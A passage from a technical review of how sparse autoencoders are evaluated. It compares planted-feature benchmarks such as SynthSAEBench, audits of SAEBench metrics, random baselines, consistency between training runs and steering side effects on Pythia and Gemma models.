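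None of the 200 SAEs recovered all the features, which required every feature to have its own latent with a similarity of at least 0.95. Across all runs, only 215 of 51,200 features met that standard. The reconstruction error was still no more than about a thousandth of the activations' typical squared length. The SAEs achieved this by using a share of their latents 10 to 28 times the share of planted features that were active. Conjecture's 2022 test had a similar result when its penalty was too weak. In Plascencia's runs, however, the latents aligned best with the features at a penalty of 0.003 and less well at 0.01, so a stronger penalty might not help.

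More training also made little difference. Doubling the number of updates at the best penalty moved the median similarity from 0.727 to 0.729, and training on small random batches, the usual method, reached 0.739. Plascencia then ran the small-batch version on all 165 combinations of settings, another 3,300 runs, and again found no full recovery.

The runs also contained no latents that merged two features, although sparsity can favour such latents when features are hierarchical. Plascencia concludes that trained SAEs need not reach the best solution of their objective. For SAEs like these, we cannot use either the planted dictionary or the objective's best dictionary to predict what training will find.

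High explained variance is weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has learned the planted features, as a calculation for the 3,200-feature simulator shows. Suppose the dictionary holds 3,200 random directions, none of them a planted feature. The direction closest to any given vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it, so subtracting that component removes about 12% of the squared length. After 20 such steps, about a tenth is left. An encoder that picks latents this way could therefore explain roughly 90% of the variance without learning any of the features.

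Matching Pursuit picks its latents in this way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied SynthSAEBench's number of dimensions, normally 768, from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, and explained variance fell for every architecture except Matching Pursuit. Its explained variance rose, while its MCC and F1 fell. The random-dictionary calculation also predicts a rise in explained variance, from about 20% in 1,536 dimensions to 35% in 768 and 70% in 256, with 25 picks from 4,096 random directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit SAEs exploit the overlap between features to improve reconstruction without learning the features.

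### Why the rankings disagree

One explanation for Matryoshka's opposite results would be that it is designed for general and specific concepts, which SynthSAEBench has and the 3,200-feature simulator lacks. However, Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on SynthSAEBench data, and Matryoshka came last there too. They scored recovery with the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), the score from Conjecture's 2022 test:

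| Architecture | L0 of 20: explained variance | L0 of 20: MMCS | L0 of 100: explained variance | L0 of 100: MMCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Both teams used the same simulator, so the data cannot account for this reversal. The remaining possible causes are the number of latents, the score and the way each team trained its SAEs.

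Korznikov and colleagues almost certainly used more latents than Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. If the MMCS is an average over all 16,384 features, as the definition implies, an SAE with 4,096 latents could not reach 0.825. Each latent would have to match four features on average, and a direction midway between four perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with each. Korznikov and colleagues normally use 32 latents per dimension, which would be 24,576 here, enough for every feature. The SAEs of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to leave out at least three quarters of the features.

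MCC doesn't count the features that a narrow SAE has no latents for, whereas MMCS falls for every rare feature the SAE misses. Matryoshka's emphasis on general, common features may help with MCC and do little for MMCS.

Training recipes may matter as much as architecture. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added a loss term they had designed to revive Matryoshka's dead latents, which almost never fire, and it improved the scores, especially at low L0. They also tuned some of JumpReLU's settings for synthetic data. Korznikov and colleagues kept the hyperparameters from their own simulator. Identical training conditions, as in the large image study, can be unfair to a method that needs different settings, but separate tuning can favour whichever method is tuned the most.

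Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, which clearly performed best in the other team's experiments. Nobody has yet compared TopK and Matryoshka with the same number of latents, the same metrics and equally careful tuning, which would be the most direct way to settle the disagreement.

### How much tuning can add

*Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a 2026 post by Chanin, suggests how much a score depends on tuning. Chanin told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to improve an SAE's scores on SynthSAEBench and let it run experiments in a loop, with occasional suggestions. Claude started from the best Matryoshka result and raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84.

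Some of the changes affected only the training, such as starting the SAE with a higher L0 and lowering it gradually to the target. The most original change was to the encoder, which makes a first estimate of the active latents and then corrects it in a few steps, using an algorithm from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning. With more than three steps, explained variance went up but the latents tracked the planted features less well. Matching Pursuit has the same problem.

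A commenter on the post reported an F1 of 0.989 from a similar experiment, using a method that checks each active latent after encoding and switches it off if removing it would not hurt the reconstruction. This is higher than the probes' 0.974, so the probes' score is not an upper limit. A probe tests for each feature separately, while this method can discount an apparent signal that other active latents already explain.

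The MCC gains were smaller, partly because there is a limit to how high an SAE this narrow can score. When Chanin simulated a perfect encoder by training a decoder with 4,096 latents on the features' true activations, MCC was only about 0.87, probably because of feature hedging. Since random directions would score about 0.15, the useful range of MCC for an SAE on this benchmark is about 0.15 to 0.87 rather than 0 to 1.

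Chanin suspects that part of the improvement comes from over-optimising for one simulator, and planned to build several with different properties. An automated search can try hundreds of ideas and keep whatever raises the score, including changes that only work on that simulator's data. In the image study, even a simple choice of method and strength lost most of its advantage on a different dataset.

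### L0 and the choice of score

Raising L0 improves recall but lowers precision. When L0 is low, a latent's firings are usually correct, but it misses many of the feature's occurrences. A higher L0 lets it detect more of them, but it also fires more often when the feature is absent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this trade-off in the SynthSAEBench results, as others had on language models.

Chanin plotted F1 and MCC for 35 SAEs, one for each combination of five architectures and seven L0 values. F1 fell steadily from L0 = 15 upwards for every architecture except Matryoshka, whose F1 peaked at an L0 of around 25 to 30. MCC, which ignores when latents fire, rose gently or levelled off over the same range. For most architectures, choosing L0 by F1 would therefore give a lower value than choosing it by MCC.

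The true average of 34 active features is also the wrong L0 target for F1, because an SAE this narrow has no latent for many of the 34, and firing other latents in their place lowers precision. Extra firing lowers MMCS as little as it lowers MCC. In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, raising L0 from 20 to 100, almost three times the true average, improved MMCS for all four architectures.

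Matryoshka also did worse at an L0 of 15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to dead latents. Many of these latents still fired occasionally, so the team suspects that the SAEs had settled into poor solutions. Comparing architectures at a single L0 could therefore put Matryoshka ahead or behind, depending on the L0 chosen.

### Random seeds

Seeds mattered much less than in the image study, where they accounted for about 41% of the variation in scores. For most SAEs on SynthSAEBench, the standard deviation over five seeds was too small to see on the plots. In Plascencia's experiment, 20 differently initialised SAEs also had very similar training losses in the setting plotted.

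Averaging probably explains much of the difference. On dSprites, MIG averages over five factors, so a model that fails to separate one of them can lose up to 0.2. On SynthSAEBench, MCC averages over 4,096 latents, so one bad latent lowers the score by at most about 0.0002. Differences between seeds largely cancel out unless they affect thousands of latents in the same way.

SAEs trained with different seeds can score about the same and still learn different latents. Nelson and colleagues' TopK runs learned clearly different dictionaries from the same data. The seed can therefore matter a great deal to someone studying a particular latent, even if it hardly matters for ranking architectures. The concern for these rankings is choices such as the L0 or the score, whose effects more seeds would not reveal.

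### Which rankings survive changes to the simulator?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed one property of SynthSAEBench at a time and trained the five architectures again, usually with an L0 of 25:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Stronger correlations between features | F1 falls slightly, MCC is mixed |
| More complex patterns of correlation | almost no effect |
| Lower firing rates, with L0 reduced to match | Matryoshka still best on MCC and F1 |
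| Deeper hierarchy, with six levels | Matryoshka still best on MCC and F1 |
| More variable firing strengths | MCC rises and F1 falls for every architecture; standard L1 has the best MCC when strengths vary most |

Matching Pursuit kept its lead in explained variance, and Matryoshka generally stayed ahead on F1. The ranking by MCC was less stable. When firing strengths varied widely, the standard L1 SAE had the best MCC of all five, and the team does not know why. The same SAE did poorly on every score in the deeper hierarchy.

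The most variable setting is extreme, with feature strengths that have a standard deviation of 10 around a mean of 4 to 5. About a third of the draws are negative, and the simulator sets them to zero. But nobody knows how much feature strengths vary in a language model, so it is hard to say how much variation is unrealistic. A researcher who had built the simulator with as much variation as this setting has could have concluded that the oldest architecture finds the best directions.

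These tests, which all left out TopK, show that Matryoshka's lead on F1 does not depend on one exact set of simulator settings. Because they all used 4,096 latents, they leave open whether the lead depends on the number of latents, one of the main differences between the two teams' experiments.

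## Do results on planted features carry over to language models?

Nobody can check this directly, because nobody has a list of the features inside a language model. Researchers can, however, train the same architectures on both kinds of data and compare the results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this for SynthSAEBench and found five patterns that earlier work had already reported for language-model SAEs:

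- Matryoshka SAEs have the best latents, although they reconstruct the activations poorly.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct the activations best but have poor latents.
- SAE latents detect features less accurately than logistic regression probes trained on labelled examples.
- A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well.

They concluded that results on the benchmark transfer to real models. The match is encouraging, since opposite results would have counted against the simulator. But researchers, including Chanin, had published all five patterns before the simulator existed, so the match doesn't test a new prediction. The team had also tuned some of JumpReLU's settings for synthetic data, which may have helped to produce the fifth pattern. The first two patterns still held when the team lowered the firing rates or deepened the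 hierarchy, so many different simulators would probably reproduce them. They are therefore weak evidence that this simulator has the right settings.

### What a pass or a failure would show

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test, arguing that an architecture that fails when activations really are sums of directions is unlikely to work on a real model.

This argument holds if real activations are at least as hard to decompose as simulated ones. That is plausible with respect to linearity, since some concepts in language models may not be single directions. But simulated activations could be harder in other ways. If real features had less hierarchy, for example, an architecture that failed in simulation because of absorption might do better on a language model.

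Passing a test on planted features is harder to interpret than failing one. A pass shows that an architecture recovers features when they have the properties the simulator gives them, and most of those properties cannot be measured in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the typical length of the simulated activation vectors to one layer of Pythia-160M, but the main settings, including the number of features and the amount of superposition, remain guesses.

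Superposition may be the least worrying of these, because the overlap between directions grows very slowly with the number of features. By a rough calculation for a model the size of Gemma-2-2b, the cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour would be about 0.10 if the model had a million features in random directions, and 0.13 if it had a billion. No similar argument limits the error in the hierarchy or the correlations.

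The team therefore recommends developing an architecture on the simulator and then confirming the result on language-model benchmarks. This works only if better SAEs score higher on those benchmarks.

### How reliable are the language-model benchmarks?

The standard collection of such tests is SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025. Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, audited six of its tests:

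- **Sparse probing** trains a classifier to recognise a property of a text, such as its language, from a few latents. It uses five datasets.
- **Sae-probes** does the same with 113 datasets and a more carefully tuned classifier.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a classifier on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are men. It then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
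- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** switches off the latents that matter most for recognising one class, such as one profession, and checks whether recognition of the other classes survives.
- **Automated interpretation** asks one language model to describe a latent and a second to predict from the description when the latent fires.
- **RAVEL** edits latents to change one fact about something, such as which country a city is in, and checks that other facts about it stay the same.

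Chanin first scored the same Gemma-2-2b SAE five times, changing only the random seed of the test. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the mean for sae-probes with five latents and 39% for TPP with ten. Chanin also calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single run of each to be informative. The required gap is about 0.008 for sae-probes with five latents and 0.086 for SCR with 500.

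Chanin next tested whether the scores could separate SAEs that really differ, using four variants of a Matryoshka SAE trained on Gemma-2-2b. The variants differed only in how many nested groups of latents each training step used. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds and scored every run at nine points in training, so the variation in each metric could be divided among the variant, the seed and the point in training.

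There were 34 metrics, counting the different settings of each test and basic measures such as reconstruction error. For only seven of them, the variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation, a level that pure noise would exceed less than once in a thousand trials. Four of the seven were basic measures. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and one of RAVEL's scores.

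| Metric | Variant | Training seed | Point in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Sae-probes, one latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| SCR, ten latents | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

On nine of the 34 metrics, each of the three seeds gave a different winner. That is fewer than the roughly 13 expected if winners were random, since the three seeds would then give three different winners 37.5% of the time. Chanin therefore treats the count as an illustration of the noise, not as separate evidence.

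The audit cannot show whether the tests missed real differences in quality. The four variants had a consistent order on reconstruction error, but their latents may have been almost equally good, in which case they would have been hard to rank even with a perfect test. The finding matters in practice either way, because architecture papers often compare variants about this similar.

Chanin also measured how far the metrics agreed with each other. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for four very different SAEs (BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each at an L0 of 50 and 100) and 0.08 for the four similar Matryoshka variants. With four SAEs in each group, swapping two of them in a ranking changes the correlation considerably, but the drop fits the other results. On the similar variants, even the sparse probing rankings with one latent and with ten disagreed, with a correlation of −0.4.

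SCR and TPP had a more basic fault. With 50 or more latents switched off, their scores fell during training for all four SAEs, which were very different from one another. Taken literally, this would mean training makes an SAE worse.

### Checking the benchmarks against planted features

A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin used planted features to check the language-model tests. The audit included 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench. It also included artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP, in which the concept to recognise was a planted feature or a combination of several. If a test works, SAEs with a higher MCC or F1 should also score higher on it.

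| Test | Latents used | Rank correlation with MCC | Rank correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

These figures cover features that are common enough for the SAEs to have room for them. Sparse probing came out best, but it was too easy with 16 latents and single features. Almost every SAE scored above 0.99, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On SCR with ten latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the oracle Chanin added, whose latents match the planted features exactly. Without the oracle, SCR had looked reasonable.

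SCR's result also depended on the simulator. Its correlation with MCC was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more and −0.10 when features fired more often. Each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs, so the gap is probably exaggerated. Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six.

The planted-feature check could not include automated interpretation, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a model whose answers can change. It also assumes that the simulator resembles a language model closely enough to be used for judging the tests, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had proposed using the tests to confirm results from the simulator. Agreement between the simulator and the tests is useful, but it is not an independent check on either.

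Another experiment in the audit shows that the two kinds of score often measure different parts of an SAE. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2b, so each latent fired as before but wrote the wrong direction. Scores for sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretation barely changed (0.857 against 0.858 for sparse probing), because these methods use only the encoder. MCC uses only the decoder. Sparse probing can track MCC across trained SAEs because training improves the encoder and decoder together, but the two scores need not move together.

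### Trained SAEs against random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE could score on a language model if part of it never learned anything. They trained three kinds of baseline:

- The **frozen decoder** has random directions that never change, and only the encoder learns.
- The **frozen encoder** has random encoder weights, so training can adjust only each latent's threshold and its decoder direction.
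- The **soft-frozen decoder** has directions that can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

In their main comparison, on Gemma-2-2b, the baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 for causal editing, measured with RAVEL. They concluded that passing the standard tests is not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

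The headline figures come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, where chance is 0.5 for probing:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
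| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder does well on probing and badly on editing. Chanin's shuffling experiment suggests that this is because probing does not use the decoder, so the part that probing measures can still learn when the decoder is frozen. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter baseline for probing, and it scored 0.638 against the trained SAE's 0.721. Editing does use the decoder, and on that test the frozen decoder scored 0.554 against the trained SAE's 0.720. The trained SAE is clearly ahead in this table when a baseline freezes the part that a test depends on.

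The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 with almost any feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By a rough calculation, the closest of the 73,728 random directions in such an SAE would have a similarity of only about 0.09 with a given feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculated that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of pointing exactly along a given feature, but it can still learn to point much closer to one than a random direction would. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31 with a feature, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637.

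They also tested the differences for significance across two models, three layers and two architectures. The trained SAE was significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, so the baselines do not match it overall.

Editing scores on two of the three layers are uninformative. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2b, the trained SAEs scored about 0.51 and every baseline scored between 0.49 and 0.51. On Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored only about 0.53.

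The main criticism still holds in a weaker form. In probing, a random encoder achieved more than half of the trained SAE's advantage over chance, and about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. With tens of thousands of latents, some will fit a concept by luck. A researcher can therefore learn little from a probing score of 0.64 without knowing what a random encoder would score.

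In Chanin's audit, an SAE with random encoder and decoder weights, adjusted to the same L0 as a trained SAE, scored clearly lower on all six tests. It still reached 0.744 on sparse probing with five latents, against 0.858 for the trained SAE, and Chanin warns that someone could mistake an SAE with such a score for a weak but meaningful one.

Korznikov and colleagues addressed the objection that SAEs might represent concepts with groups of latents, which would make it unfair to test one latent at a time. Even when the classifier could use five latents, the best baselines were only 3 to 8 percent behind the SAEs. They also argued that researchers label and edit latents individually, so an SAE that worked only in groups would not serve its main purpose. They criticized the tests and did not claim that SAEs fail in general. They recommended training the three baselines alongside every new architecture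 and reporting the gap on each test.

The same experiments also tested TopK, which had recovered 99.9% of the features in their simulator. On Gemma-2-2b, frozen versions of TopK came about as close to the trained version as frozen versions of the other architectures did to theirs, and the team concluded that TopK's advantage had not transferred. But if the tests cannot show whether an SAE has found a model's features, they cannot support that conclusion, and it is still unknown whether TopK's advantage carries over.

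### Do two training runs find the same features?

Another way to test an SAE without knowing the true features is to train it again with a different seed and compare the features. According to Chanin, Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that otherwise identical runs share only about 30% of their features. Song and colleagues describe this figure as the low end and attribute it to standard SAEs.

Song and colleagues propose that researchers routinely measure this consistency. They compute the MCC between two learned dictionaries, rather than between a learned dictionary and the planted one. They trained several architectures on Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 latents and three seeds, and TopK reached about 0.80. Two random dictionaries of that size would score around 0.15 or less.

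For each architecture they tried many settings and kept the one with the highest consistency, so 0.80 is closer to the best achievable result than to what a typical user gets. The 0.80 is also an average similarity, whereas the 30% is a share of features, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

The average hides a strong dependence on how often a latent fires:

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity between runs |
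|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| over 26,700 | 33 | 0.96 |

Here a result on planted features did carry over. Song and colleagues had first trained SAEs on artificial data in which a few groups of features were common and most were rare. They found that the common features matched better between runs than the rare ones.

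Their ranking of architectures partly carried over. TopK beat the standard SAE on artificial data, and TopK and BatchTopK were the two most consistent architectures on Pythia-160M. BatchTopK had recovered almost none of the planted features in Korznikov and colleagues' simulator. Consistency is a different measure from recovery, but a dictionary as bad as that simulator suggested would be unlikely to be so consistent.

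Korznikov and colleagues suggested that SAEs may do well by making small adjustments to random directions. They had noticed that a JumpReLU SAE reached most of its final explained variance in the first 5% of training, while its directions barely moved. The results on Pythia-160M also limit this idea, because the TopK SAEs' directions could not have matched so well between runs if they had stayed that close to their different random starting points.

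Pairs of latents with similar directions usually had similar interpretations. Song and colleagues had one language model write an explanation for each latent in a pair, and another rate how similar the two explanations were from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a direction similarity above 0.58, which were 83% of the total, and 4.1 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58.

Training runs can be highly consistent with one another and still find the wrong features. In Song and colleagues' artificial data, consistency was usually lower than recovery. With 160 latents for 80 features, for example, MCC was 0.95 against the planted features and 0.77 between runs. Song and colleagues therefore treat consistency as a practical lower bound on recovery. But their data had no parent and child features. In the earlier example of absorption, every run that minimised its loss would learn the same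 wrong dictionary, so consistency would be 1 while MCC against the planted features would be 0.85.

### Known concepts in real text

A middle way between simulated activations and ordinary text is to plant the concepts in sentences and let a real language model produce the activations. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 380,000 sentences from a set of grammar rules. Each had a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2b, trained SAEs on the activations, and scored the latents against the labels with MCC and an extended version of DCI.

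Disentanglement and informativeness were high for every type of SAE, so most latents responded to one concept and the full code held nearly all the information. Completeness was low, because a classifier generally needed about ten latents to recognise a concept as well as it could.

Low completeness may not be the SAE's fault. Experimenters can label a sentence as being about science without knowing whether the model has a single feature for science. It could have separate features for laboratories, planets and medicine, and an SAE that found all three would correctly split the concept. Planted directions avoid this problem because the experimenter decides what the features are.

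Mueller and colleagues also made concepts occur together more often in the training sentences, for example positive sentiment with the science domain. Labelled probes outperformed the SAEs until the correlation reached about 0.9. For one type of SAE, trained on the differences between pairs of activations, MCC stayed stable even when the two concepts always occurred together. Training on pairs had also helped image models when factors were correlated.

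The team then tested whether each concept could be controlled separately. For each concept value, such as "past tense", they steered the model by setting the latent that correlated best with that value to five times its maximum in the training data. They used classifiers on the model's last layer to measure how the odds of every concept had changed.

Selectivity is the change in the intended concept divided by the total change in the values of all the other concepts. These are the averages when the concepts in the training sentences were only weakly correlated:

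| SAE | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Trained on differences | 0.29 | 0.37 |

At 0.25, the other concepts together changed four times as much as the intended one. That total covers seven to nine values, so each changed about half as much as the intended concept on average. Steering did move the intended concept in the expected direction, and a few latents were much more selective than average, but side effects were common despite the high disentanglement scores.

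Each latent had side effects of its own, and interference between latents does not explain them. When Mueller and colleagues steered two latents at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects. They point to Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), who found that the latents that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output. The strength of the intervention may also contribute, since five times a latent's highest value is far outside anything the model normally encounters.

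The sentences were simpler than ordinary text and covered only four concepts, so the size of the side effects may not generalise. But the experiment measured how steering changes a model's output, which is impossible with simulated activations because no model computes an output from them. Even if an SAE matched every planted direction and every firing exactly, a researcher would still have to steer a real model to find out what the SAE's latents control.
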